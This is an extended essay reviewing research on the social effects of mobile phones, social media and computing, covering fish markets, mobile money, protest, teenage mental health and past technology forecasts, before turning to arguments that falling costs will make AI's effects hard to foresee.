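*The Digital Provide* (Robert Jensen, 2007) studied sardine fishing in northern Kerala, India. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing boats at 15 beach markets every week from 1996 to 2001. Mobile phone service reached three stretches of the coast in turn, in 1997, 1998 and 2000, and the signal extended about 25 kilometres out to sea. Before an area had service, crews nearly always sold at their home beach, because they had time and fuel for only one market a day and couldn't know the price elsewhere. On a day with a big local catch, some threw fish away while buyers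 a few kilometres along the coast went home with nothing.

Once crews could phone ahead, they landed their fish where buyers were short of fish. Each time phone service reached a stretch of coast, prices there converged, while prices stayed far apart where it had not yet arrived. The standard deviation of the price across markets fell from 60 to 70 percent of the average price to 15 percent or less. Waste, which had been 5 to 8 percent of the catch, practically disappeared. Crews' profits rose by about 8 percent, and consumers paid about 4 percent less.

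Three stretches of coast are a small sample, but chance could explain the result only if the same coincidence had happened three times, each on the right date. It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. Fish rots within hours, so a crew that picks the wrong beach can lose its whole catch, whereas grain keeps for months. Jenny Aker's *Information from Markets Near and Far* (2010) found that mobile phones reduced differences in grain prices between markets in Niger by 10 to 16 percent, a much smaller effect than in Kerala. When Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten gave farmers in 100 Indian villages a service that sent crop prices by text message, the farmers got no better prices on average. Phones can clearly make markets work better, but how much they help depends on whether people can act on what they learn.

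Most of this is old trade done with better information. *Market Integration, Demand, and the Growth of Firms* (Jensen and Nolan Miller, 2018), a later study of the same coast, found something closer to a change in kind among boatbuilders. Fishermen who landed at distant beaches saw other builders' boats and learned which lasted longest, though nobody had bought a phone for that purpose. The best builders took customers from the others and grew, and many of the weaker ones closed.

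Kenya's M-PESA, launched in 2007, let people send money by phone. A customer pays cash to a local agent, usually a shopkeeper, and sends the credit by text message to someone who collects cash from another agent. Kenyans working in cities already sent money home, often by bus or with a friend, but that was slow and the money sometimes never arrived.

William Jack and Tavneet Suri first studied how families coped with shocks such as illness or a failed harvest. In *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (2014), they found that households without M-PESA cut their consumption by about 7 percent after such a shock, while users hardly cut theirs. Users received more money, from more people and from further away, because cheaper transfers allowed more relatives and friends to help in time.

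In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), Suri and Jack compared households by how many new agents had opened within a kilometre of their homes between 2008 and 2010, using a 2014 survey of about 1,600 households. Where more agents had opened, consumption was higher, especially in households headed by women. Scaled up to the whole country, the estimates imply that M-PESA lifted 194,000 households, 2 percent of the total, out of extreme poverty, and that 185,000 women moved from farming into business.

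Those totals are less certain than the findings about shocks. Agents may have chosen to open in places that were about to prosper, although Suri and Jack found little sign of this in earlier data. Milford Bateman and colleagues objected in 2019 that the study leaves out failed businesses and people who got into debt. A randomised experiment in Bangladesh avoids the problem of location. For *Poverty and Migration in the Digital Age* (2021), Jean Lee and colleagues taught randomly selected poor rural families and their relatives in the city to use mobile banking. Among those who took it up, money sent home rose by 26 percent and consumption in the villages by 7.5 percent, but the relatives in the city reported worse health. It is therefore well established that cheap transfers help poor families through hard times, but the size of their effect on national poverty is still uncertain.

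### Phones and politics

Rich and politically active areas usually get phone coverage early, so a simple comparison would blame phones for unrest that would have happened anyway. *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei's study of all of Africa from 1998 to 2012, addresses this problem by using differences in how often lightning strikes. Lightning damages phone masts and makes them more expensive to protect, so coverage spread more slowly where storms are frequent. If lightning affects protest only by slowing the network's spread, comparing protest in stormy and calm areas shows the effect of phones.

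They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide and counted protests in each. In good years coverage made little difference. But when a country's economic growth fell by 4 percentage points, protests rose by roughly 10 to 20 percent more in covered areas than in areas without a signal, depending on the source of the protest data. Phones seem to have spread news of the downturn and let people know that others were going to march. The second is a network effect, since few people want to protest alone. These were mostly basic phones with calls and texts, so the result doesn't depend on social media.

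*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, studies the next step, from calls to mobile internet. It combines data on 3G coverage with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. The researchers compared changes within regions as coverage grew, and checked the result using the frequency of lightning, which slows the rollout of 3G. Going from no 3G coverage to full coverage lowered the share of people with confidence in their government by about 6 percentage points.

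3G reduced confidence in government most where governments censored newspapers and television but not the internet, and had no effect where they censored the internet. After corruption scandals such as the Panama Papers, people with 3G became more likely to think their government was corrupt. So people seem to have lost confidence partly because they were better informed. But in Europe, populist parties were the only opposition parties to gain votes, which is harder to explain if voters had only become better informed.

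Both studies are large and use differences that nobody chose for political reasons, so an average effect is fairly well established. The effect is modest, and it depends on the state of the economy in one study and on censorship in the other. Neither result shows that phones favour democracy, since populist parties can use phones to organise as well as other groups can.

### What happens when people log off

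Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in stages before opening to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, combines the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with a health survey of more than 430,000 students. It compares changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it.

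Mental health got worse at colleges where Facebook arrived. The number of students reporting severe depression rose by about 7 percent, and the number reporting an anxiety disorder rose by about 20 percent. Students who were likely to compare badly with others, for example because they lived off campus or had credit card debt, suffered more. A strength of this design is that it captures effects on students who never joined, because a whole college got Facebook at about the same time. Its main weakness is its age, since the Facebook of 2005 had no video and no feed picked by an algorithm, and students used it on computers.

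Later experiments measured the effect of taking social media away. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paid a random selection of American users about $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed an hour a day, some of which they spent watching television alone and some with friends and family. Afterwards they knew less about the news, but their views on policy were less polarised. Once the four weeks were over, they used Facebook about a fifth less than they had before the experiment.

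Allcott and a larger team repeated the experiment before the 2020 election, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users. The treatment groups stayed off the platform for six weeks and the control groups for one. The effect on polarisation was close to zero, so the earlier political result looks fragile. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) finds a small improvement in how users of both platforms felt, mainly among people over 35 on Facebook and women under 25 on Instagram.

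In *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention, Mental Health, and Subjective Well-Being* (2025), Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada to install an app that blocked all internet access on the phone for two weeks. Calls and texts still worked, and participants could go online at a computer. One group began at once and the other two weeks later, so each served as a comparison for the other. Average screen time fell from more than five hours a day to under three.

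The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ. An improvement of 0.09 would move an average person ahead of about 4 more people in every 100, and an improvement of 0.5 would move them ahead of about 19 more.

| Study | What changed | Effect on well-being or mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Facebook arrived at a college | 0.085 worse |
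| Allcott and colleagues, 2018 | four weeks without Facebook | 0.09 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | six weeks without Facebook instead of one | 0.06 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | six weeks without Instagram instead of one | 0.04 better |
| Castelo and colleagues | two weeks without mobile internet | about 0.5 better |

The Facebook and Instagram results agree closely despite different methods and years. A small average harm to adults' mood is about as well established as anything in this field. The effect in the last row is much larger and much less certain. Participants had volunteered to give up mobile internet and knew when they were doing it, so some probably felt better because they expected to. Only about a quarter kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. Still, participants also did better on a computer test of sustained attention, which is harder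 for expectations to influence. Losing all mobile internet is also a bigger change than losing one app, since people who leave Facebook can open something else.

Participants without mobile internet spent more time with other people, outdoors and exercising. Together with the 2018 Facebook experiment, this result is the best evidence that phones caused some of the decline in time spent together. It doesn't show how much of the decline they caused, because a two-week break is very different from twenty years in which friends, cafés and employers have all adjusted to phones.

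### The dispute over teenagers

In the government's Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the share of American high school girls who said they had felt persistently sad or hopeless in the past year rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 57 percent in 2021, then fell to 53 percent in 2023. Among boys, it rose from 21 percent in 2011 to 28 percent in 2023. Teenagers got smartphones in the same period, and they now spend an average of 4.8 hours a day on apps such as TikTok and Instagram, according to a Gallup figure that Pandey cites.

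The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media are the main cause of the rise in teenage mental illness. He says they take time from sleep and friends and expose girls in particular to constant comparison. Candice Odgers, who studies adolescent development, replied in a 2024 review for *Nature* that the evidence doesn't support this. She thinks troubled teenagers may turn to social media more, and that other causes, such as economic hardship and violence, deserve more attention.

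The sceptics' best-known result is from Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's *The Association between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), which used surveys of 355,358 teenagers. It found that differences in technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in well-being. Jean Twenge, Haidt and others objected that this analysis combined television, games and social media, and boys with girls. They find a link several times stronger, though still modest, when they look only at girls' social media use.

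Following the same children over time should help to show whether social media use or depression comes first, but recent results conflict. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to be higher the next year, while a rise in symptoms did not predict more social media use. In January 2026 a University of Manchester team reported that, among about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 followed over three school years, heavier social media use did not predict later anxiety or depression in girls or boys.

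Another result from January 2026 suggests why a single average might mislead. *Social Media Use and Well-Being Across Adolescent Development*, by Ben Singh and colleagues, analysed surveys of 100,991 Australian pupils. Moderate users generally had the highest well-being. The heaviest users did badly, especially girls in early adolescence. By the later school years, pupils who used no social media also did badly, particularly boys. A teenager whose friends arrange everything in a group chat misses out by staying off it, but isolated teenagers may also have less reason to go online.

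Experiments on teenagers are scarce. In Denmark, Jesper Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 89 families either to carry on as usual or to hand in their smartphones and limit leisure screen time to three hours a week. After two weeks, the children in the second group had clearly fewer emotional and social difficulties. But their parents rated them knowing which group they were in, and the children gave up most television as well as phones. School phone restrictions may reduce use too little to show whether phones affect well-being. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English schools and found no difference in well-being between those that restricted phones and those that allowed them, probably because pupils in the stricter schools didn't use their phones much less over the whole day.

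As a rough calculation, if girls' distress follows a bell curve, the whole curve would have to shift by about 0.43 standard deviations to raise the share above a fixed level from 36 to 53 percent. Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a fifth as much. Braghieri and his co-authors estimate by another method that social media could explain about a quarter of the rise in severe depression among college students. To explain the whole rise among girls, social media would have to harm them five times as much as early Facebook harmed students. That is conceivable, since girls of 13 may be more vulnerable and today's apps take up far more time, but no study has shown it.

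Haidt's side has a good argument that most studies find small effects because they compare individuals. If a whole class moves its social life online, a girl without a phone loses her friends' company too, so comparing her with her classmates will show little difference. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this idea on American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if everyone else stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for all the students at their college, including themselves, to be off it. For Instagram the amounts were $47 and $10. Many stayed on these apps mainly because others did, a network effect that left them worse off.

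Only a test on whole groups of teenagers can settle how large such an effect is. Australia began one in December 2025, when a law took effect requiring the large platforms to keep out children under 16. But a comparison group will be hard to find because the law applied nationwide on the same day.

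## How well the social effects could be predicted from the transistor trend

If falling transistor costs had determined computers' effects on society, the people who knew the trend best should have been able to predict those effects. Several of them published forecasts, and most of the dates they forecast for have now passed.

### Forecasts by people who knew the trend

The table gives rough scores to nine predictions by Moore, by Licklider and Taylor, by Weiser and by Bell.

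| Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965: home computers | on sale by 1977 | right |
| Moore, 1965: portable communicators for individuals | US cellular service from 1983 | right |
| Licklider and Taylor, 1968: communities based on shared interests instead of location | common online since the 1980s | right |
| Licklider and Taylor, 1968: hardly any business trips | business travel grew for most of the next 50 years | wrong |
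| Licklider and Taylor, 1968: no more unemployment | about 5 percent of the world's workforce is unemployed | wrong |
| Weiser, 1991: hundreds of computers in every room | about 20 connected devices in a typical American home | far too high |
| Weiser, 1991: computers that people stop noticing | true of the chips in cars and ovens, false of phones | half right |
| Bell, 2008: phone-sized devices become the world's personal computer around 2010 | smartphones began to outsell PCs in late 2010 | right |
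| Bell, 2008: tens of billions to a trillion dust-sized wireless sensors | roughly 20 billion connected devices, few of them tiny | mostly wrong |

The forecasters generally did well on devices and connections and badly on behaviour, although they were right about online communities and wrong about dust-sized sensors. Some forecasts were also easier than others. When Bell wrote about phones, he was looking only two years ahead and the iPhone was already on sale.

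Moore predicted home computers, electronic controls for cars and a digital wristwatch, which he thought needed only a display. But he gave no dates for any of these devices and wrote almost nothing about what people would do with them. He thought large systems, such as telephone exchanges and more powerful computers, had the most potential. In the 1970s an engineer suggested that Intel build a home computer. Moore later recalled that the engineer could think of only one use for it, storing recipes. Moore himself couldn't see why anyone would want one, and Intel dropped the idea.

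Licklider and Taylor wrote much more about daily life, so they had more chances to be wrong. They expected people online to be happier because they would choose their company by common interests instead of "accidents of proximity". People did gain that choice, but the experiments on Facebook suggest that it hasn't made them happier on average. Licklider and Taylor also assumed that a good link between two computers would replace a business trip. But cheap communication also helps companies find customers and partners on other continents, whom their staff then want to meet.

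Licklider and Taylor's 1968 prediction that unemployment would disappear was at least half a joke. They wrote that each new generation of computers would need new software, until the whole world was busy with an "infinite crescendo of on-line interactive debugging". The prediction also depended on the network transforming education. Unemployment in the United States averaged 3.6 percent in 1968 and has been higher in nearly every year since. Licklider and Taylor did recognize that much would depend on whether being online was "a privilege or a right", and warned that a network available only to a few could widen intellectual inequality.

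Weiser's hardware forecasts were good. He expected that by 2000 a single chip would perform a billion operations a second, and processors of about that speed went on sale that year. He also recognised that software and wireless networks would be harder than chips. He was wrong about how people would use the machines. He imagined cheap screens lying around like scrap paper for anyone to pick up when they needed one, and wrote that a pad "that must be carried from place to place is a failure". Twenty years later people were buying one personal device and carrying it everywhere.

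Weiser compared computers with electric motors as well as with writing. A factory around 1900 had a single engine that drove every machine through shafts and pulleys. By 1991 a typical car had 22 motors, and drivers never thought about them. He reasoned that people stop noticing any tool they have learned to use well, so they would stop noticing computers too. He also expected computers to relieve information overload and reduce the number of computer addicts. This reasoning works for motors, because their makers gain nothing when drivers look at them, but many companies that write phone software earn money only while people are looking at it.

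Bell said the sensors would become a true class of computer only if people found new applications for them, rather than removing the wires from old ones. So far, they have mostly been used to make old applications wireless. The closest thing to his trillion devices is the radio tag. Shops and shippers attach tens of billions of these to clothes and parcels each year, but most have no battery and work only when a tag reader powers them.

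### A hundred forecasts and a panel of judges

Nine predictions by famous people are a poor sample. Suppose 200 engineers in 1965 each named three future devices, and each device had a one-in-five chance of appearing. The chance of getting all three right is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, so one or two engineers would have a perfect record by luck. Later writers would quote those engineers. Moore's sentence about home computers is famous partly because the rest of his article came true.

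A fairer test uses a list of predictions fixed in advance. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations as "very likely" before the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each one on a scale from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

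*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to the home. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They listed 25 other innovations as "less likely" and said they would bet on these at even money, give or take a factor of five, which means a probability of at most 83 percent. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the 100 main forecasts a higher chance than that, and so were hugely overconfident.

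Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, and that their forecasts in other fields did far worse. Their confidence was nearly justified only in computers and communication. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, makes a similar point about the 1960s. Someone who extended past progress in transport, materials and medicine would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics.

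The likely explanation is that electronics, unlike hibernation, had a steady trend to extrapolate. Still, some forecasts were so vague that the judges disagreed about them. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, and cheap communication may have seemed obvious to anyone in the industry. The judges were at least independent. On the blog Hinesight, a professional futurist reports that he and his colleagues scored their own forecasts at 67 percent, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave himself 78 percent. The futurist wondered why both figures were so much higher than Albright's.

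*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions of new technology with predictions of its effects. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true, and predictions of effects were significantly less accurate. Experts in the relevant field did no better than anyone else. The sample ends before the transistor was invented, so the greater difficulty of predicting effects isn't unique to computing.

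### What the forecasters missed

Hardly anyone foresaw that advertising would pay for most online communication. Licklider and Taylor assumed people would subscribe to some services and pay per use for others. They also described a program called OLIVER, which would record what its owner read and bought, learn whom the owner admired, and handle minor matters for the owner. Companies began recording this kind of information long before programs offered that kind of help. They now keep such records on billions of people, mainly to choose which advertisements and posts to show them.

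A forecaster could have worked out part of this from costs. In 2012 Facebook took in about $5 per user, mostly from advertisers, and spent about $1.40 per user on running the service. At Licklider and Taylor's estimate of $16 an hour, one hour online would have used up three years of that revenue. Advertising can support a service only when serving a user costs less than advertisers will pay to reach that user, and cheaper computing brought the cost below that threshold. Advertising had funded radio and television for decades, so the business model was familiar. But subscriptions were affordable too, and the cost trend doesn't show which model companies will choose.

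Advertising also led to competition for attention. In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He reasoned that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is abundant. The problem was therefore predictable in general terms, but nobody seems to have predicted the feed, in which software chooses an endless series of posts to keep each person looking.

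Some forecasters did think about politics. Weiser, who helped build the technology, foresaw surveillance. He warned that hundreds of linked computers in every room could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy", and he listed marketing firms among those who might misuse the data. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, was more hopeful in 1999. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes a passage in which he expects more understanding and harmony. Neither man predicted that mobile internet would lower people's confidence in their governments.

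### The dispute over determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it. According to *Technology and the Production of Difference*, few historians of technology believe this, though the view is common outside universities. Most of these historians prefer some form of social construction, the view that politics, money and culture shape which technologies people build and how they use them.

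In a 2005 article, *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, the historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi offered Moore's law as a counterexample to social construction, the view that society shapes technology. He restates the argument in the IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*. American politics and culture went through enormous upheavals in the 1960s, yet the curve of chip density doesn't show even the bump one would expect if society shaped technology. Ceruzzi says historians, including himself, find this unnerving. He adds that he was being provocative when he suggested that social construction might be an emperor without clothes, and that he doesn't believe it is.

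A smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks that the transistor trend was independent of politics, because steady political support also produces one. In 1965 Moore wrote that new military systems almost had to use integrated circuits, and he cited the Apollo moon programme as evidence that the circuits were reliable. The United States funded both because of the Cold War, which lasted through all the upheavals of that decade.

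The historian Thomas Misa replied to Ceruzzi that technical change depends on political forces. In *Dominance of the Digital (1990–2016)* (2019), he calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, as the Computer History Museum does. David Brock, another historian, compares it to a law passed by Congress, since the industry in effect agreed to keep to it. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks the pace comes from the materials themselves, so people could do little to change it. Cyrus Mody describes both positions in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* and takes a position between them. Every company keeps up because it believes the others will, so the pace they create together seems to each of them like a fact of life.

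The history of computing costs is evidence against the idea that agreement alone kept the trend going. Computing was already getting cheaper quickly in the 1940s and 1950s, before the industry had a law to follow. Since the mid-2010s, the pace has slowed even though companies wanted it to continue.

But one of Kelly's own examples weakens his position that a technology's pace is inherent in its materials. In The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, he describes how the US Air Force began plotting aircraft progress in the early 1950s to decide which planes to fund. If his position were right, planes should have kept getting faster, but the speed record for a crewed jet has stood since 1976, largely because few customers would pay for more speed. Chips kept improving because the physics allowed it and because each improvement brought in buyers whose purchases funded the next one.

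Even if nothing could have changed the pace of chip improvement, how people used chips might still have been open to choice. Misa argues, in an essay discussed in The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, that what people conclude depends partly on the scale they study. Technology seems to drive everything when a historian studies whole centuries, while a historian who studies a single company finds many choices that could have gone differently. He recommends looking at institutions between the two scales. In communication, these include telephone companies and regulators, some of which made very different decisions about nearly identical equipment.

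### The same equipment in different countries

Videotex sent pages of text over the telephone line to a screen at home. In the late 1970s many governments and companies expected it to bring in the information age. Britain's service, Prestel, opened three years before the French one. Users had to buy an expensive decoder for their television sets, and at first outside companies couldn't connect their own computers to the system. Prestel had 76,000 subscribers after five years. Most videotex experiments in other countries, including the United States, also failed.

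Feenberg points out in *From Information to Communication* that the French service, Teletel, used no technology that the other countries lacked. But the state wanted to modernise the country and keep its telephone manufacturers in business, so the telephone company gave away the Minitel terminals. It delivered the first 4,000 in 1981 and ten years later had distributed more than five million. Newspaper publishers feared that the state would control the news, and their campaign led a new government to open the network to outside companies, thousands of which then offered services on it.

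French officials had planned the system as a way to distribute information, but apart from the telephone directory, subscribers didn't use much of that information. In 1982 hackers turned one information service's technical support function into a way for users to chat with each other, and the operators kept the feature and made a fortune from it. Other chat services followed, many of them erotic. In the summer of 1985 the traffic crashed the national data network and cut off banks and government agencies. Students used the system to coordinate a national strike in 1986, and by 1987 messaging took up 40 percent of the hours people spent on it.

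Policy can explain why France had millions of users when Britain had tens of thousands, but chips and telephone lines can't. But the French users then turned a system for data into one for talking to people, as ARPANET users had done a decade earlier. Users chose this themselves, and neither set of planners had expected it. Since it happened in two very different institutions, it suggests that many people will use a computer to reach each other if they can, whatever the computer is for.

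The difference between the countries also didn't last. France shut Teletel down in 2012, by which time the French and the British were using the same internet on the same phones. Government policy brought mass online messaging to France about fifteen years sooner, but had little effect on the eventual outcome in either country.

The internet provider AOL and the media company Time Warner agreed to merge in 2000 to combine an online community with film and television, and the merger became one of the best-known failures in business. In the IT History Society's *Moore's Law, Steve Case, and YouTube*, Ceruzzi recalls telling a journalist who asked about the merger that the idea had worked after all and was called YouTube. Cheap storage and fast connections made some service like YouTube very likely, but they didn't determine which company would own it or that amateurs would supply so much of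 the video.

Some differences between countries last. About a third of American adults use WhatsApp, while in Brazil nearly everyone with a smartphone does. The usual explanation is that Brazilian operators charged for each text message when the app appeared, while many American plans already included unlimited texts. The phones are much the same, but once a country's families and businesses have settled on one app, the network effect keeps them there long after the original reason has gone. Government policy can matter even more, since 3G did not reduce confidence in governments that censored the internet.

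### The Picturephone

AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, knew the transistor trend as well as anyone, because its laboratory had invented the transistor, but it overestimated demand for the Picturephone, its video telephone. It spent half a billion dollars on the device between 1966 and 1973, according to figures quoted in BizTech (2017). When commercial service began in Pittsburgh in June 1970, AT&T predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. After a year Pittsburgh had 33 sets, as Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports, and by July 1974 it had five.

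The service cost about $169 a month, almost $1,000 in recent money, according to Gizmodo's *A brief history of the videophone that almost was*. The picture was black and white, on a screen about five inches square. The network was far below critical mass, since an owner in Pittsburgh could see at most 32 other people.

The picture in an AT&T video call took about 300 times as much transmission capacity as the voice. If the price of transmission had halved every two years, as the price of computing did, carrying a video call would have cost as much by about 1987 as carrying a voice call did in 1970. AT&T's forecast of three million subscribers would then have been reasonable. But Roberts found that the price of line capacity was falling only tenfold every 22 years, a rate at which video calls would not have reached that cost until about 2024. Optical fibre and video compression chips, neither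 of which AT&T's engineers could have relied on in 1970, brought the cost down sooner.

Others attributed the Picturephone's failure to a lack of demand. *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) found that people liked the idea of the Picturephone but didn't want to use one themselves, and concluded that the technology was not the problem. *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, written in the 2000s, agreed that most people don't want to see or be seen on a call.

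When the pandemic came, daily participants on Zoom, a video-meeting service, rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. People had truthfully said that they had no use for video calls, but at the time almost nobody they knew could receive one. The survey that found phones unlikely to replace cameras was wrong for the same reason, because it measured demand for a product before the product was good.

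Cost alone doesn't explain when video calling caught on either. Skype offered free video calls from about 2006, but for years most people still preferred to talk or type. *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Chris Harrison, who thinks video calling took off in the pandemic because people already knew the technology and suddenly all needed it at once. The pandemic pushed its use past critical mass within a month. Someone with a perfect forecast of chip and network prices could have predicted that cheap video calls would be possible by the 2000s, but not that office workers would spend their days on them from 2020.

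### Whether the internet stopped changing

If the transistor trend drove social change directly, the two should speed up and slow down together. David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, raised a doubt about this in *Something I No Longer Believe: Is Internet Time Slowing Down?* (2019). He had once believed in "Internet time", the idea that everything online changes unusually fast, but now argued that visible change in the internet had slowed after about 2010.

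There is a good case that the internet changed less between 2009 and 2019 than in the decade before. Google, Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, the iPhone and WhatsApp all appeared between 1998 and 2009, and in 2019 they were still the main things people used. A person from 2009 would have found the internet of 2019 familiar, unlike a person from 1999 seeing the internet of 2009. Chips were still improving quickly in the 2010s, though less regularly than before, so the slowing transistor trend explains at most part of this. The large companies could also buy or copy new rivals, as Facebook did when it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014.

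In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Internet and Engaged Citizenship*, also from 2019, Karpf writes that a television bought in 1950 worked much like one bought in 2000, whereas the internet of 2019 "bears only a faint resemblance" to that of the 1990s. The two articles are compatible despite seeming to contradict each other, because most of the change since the 1990s could have happened before 2010. Karpf also explains that researchers struggle to measure the internet's political effects because, by the time they understand how people use a service, both the service and its users have changed.

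Karpf's slowdown applies to the services on offer, but their social effects came later. During the 2010s, most American adults got their first smartphone, and meeting online became the most common way for couples to meet. Behaviour changed greatly in that decade even though few new kinds of service appeared, because hundreds of millions of people were only then starting to use what engineers had built earlier.

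Karpf's argument has held up well as a description of the 2010s, but it was a good guide to later developments for only about three years at most. TikTok, which chooses videos mainly from strangers instead of friends, passed a billion monthly users in 2021, and Facebook and YouTube copied its format. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and chatbots are very different from the services Karpf described.

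## The argument from computing to AI

People who predict AI's effects from the history of computing seldom set out their argument in full. It has five premises:

1. The cost of computation fell exponentially for decades.
2. Below certain prices, computers had effects that differed in kind from their earlier uses.
3. The falling cost was a main cause of those effects.
4. The cost of cognitive work performed by machines is falling at least as fast.
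5. AI has similar cost thresholds ahead of it.

The conclusion is that AI's main effects will differ in kind from its present uses and will be hard to foresee.

Nordhaus's price series leaves little doubt that computation got exponentially cheaper, and camera phones and online dating show that some of the effects were changes in kind. The premise that cheaper computation caused these changes is only partly true, since cheap chips made them possible but institutions and users often decided when they happened and what form they took. People can at least measure how fast AI is getting cheaper.

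The premise that AI has similar thresholds ahead is the hardest to check. In the threshold model, cheaper computation helps only if the other costs are low enough, and with AI one of those costs is checking the answer. Suppose a legal letter is worth $100 to a client and a lawyer charges $150 to check a draft. Making the draft free wouldn't help the client, but making it reliable enough to use unchecked would. AI's thresholds therefore depend on reliability as well as price.

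### Altman on cheap intelligence

Altman's *Three Observations* relies heavily on how fast the price of using AI is falling. A price that falls tenfold every year drops by a factor of 100,000 over five years, while one that halves every 18 months drops by a factor of about 10. His example is the price per token, or word fragment, which he says fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024.

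Altman also writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential". Together, these claims imply increasing returns. Suppose every tenfold increase in spending adds one point of intelligence. If each point makes a model ten times as valuable, value rises in proportion to spending. If each point only triples the value, spending a million times as much adds six points and multiplies the value by 729. Super-exponential growth means that the multiplier keeps rising, so it eventually passes ten and each extra dollar adds more value than the last.

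Altman therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. OpenAI depends on that investment, and he offers no measurement of value to support the claim.

He expects little change in the short run, writing that people in 2025 would mostly spend their time as they had in 2024. In the long run he expects AI agents that work like fairly junior colleagues, perhaps a million of them in every field of office work. He also thinks anyone in 2035 should be able to use as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 had combined. The comparison with the transistor supports his caution about the short run, but the history of transistors has no parallel to the agents he expects in the long run.

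### Cheap prediction

Joshua Gans, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb say more than Altman about which uses to expect. They reason that just as the falling price of arithmetic turned photography into a calculation, the falling price of prediction will turn other tasks into predictions. Their main example in 2016 was driving. Engineers could give a warehouse vehicle rules, such as slowing down when an object approaches, but a city street presents too many situations to write rules for. So engineers put sensors on cars, recorded millions of miles of human driving, and trained software to predict what a human driver would do.

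Language models took this further than the three economists described. They can write essays, translations and computer programs by predicting the next token of a text.

The economists also expected cheaper prediction to make human judgment more valuable, because people use the two together. A doctor may predict how a patient would respond to each of two treatments, but someone still has to weigh the risks and side effects for that patient. If prediction gets cheaper, doctors will diagnose more conditions early and have more such decisions to make.

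Readers who commented on the article pointed out that the driving example undermines the claim that prediction adds to the demand for judgment. A car that predicts what a human driver would do also predicts the driver's judgment, and so replaces it. The economists had conceded that people would recast some judgments as predictions, but they thought the overall value of judgment would rise. The line between prediction and judgment is hard to draw, and it has moved as models improved.

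Radiology supports the economists so far. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026) quotes the economist Ilian Mihov, who told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that hospitals want more radiologists than before because each can now handle far more scans with AI's help. Demand could fall if hospitals come to trust the software to work without a radiologist.

### Surprises or another industrial revolution

The weak form of the conclusion is that AI will have surprising and important effects outside its present uses. The strong form is that it will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Writers often shift from one to the other, and the loose term "transformative AI" makes this easier. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, sort its meanings into three levels.

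| Level | Effect | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | practically irreversible change in one area of society | nuclear weapons in warfare |
| Transformative | practically irreversible change in most important areas of life, usually with a broad rise in productivity | electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | the same, but extreme enough to change measures of human progress and well-being radically | the agricultural and industrial revolutions |

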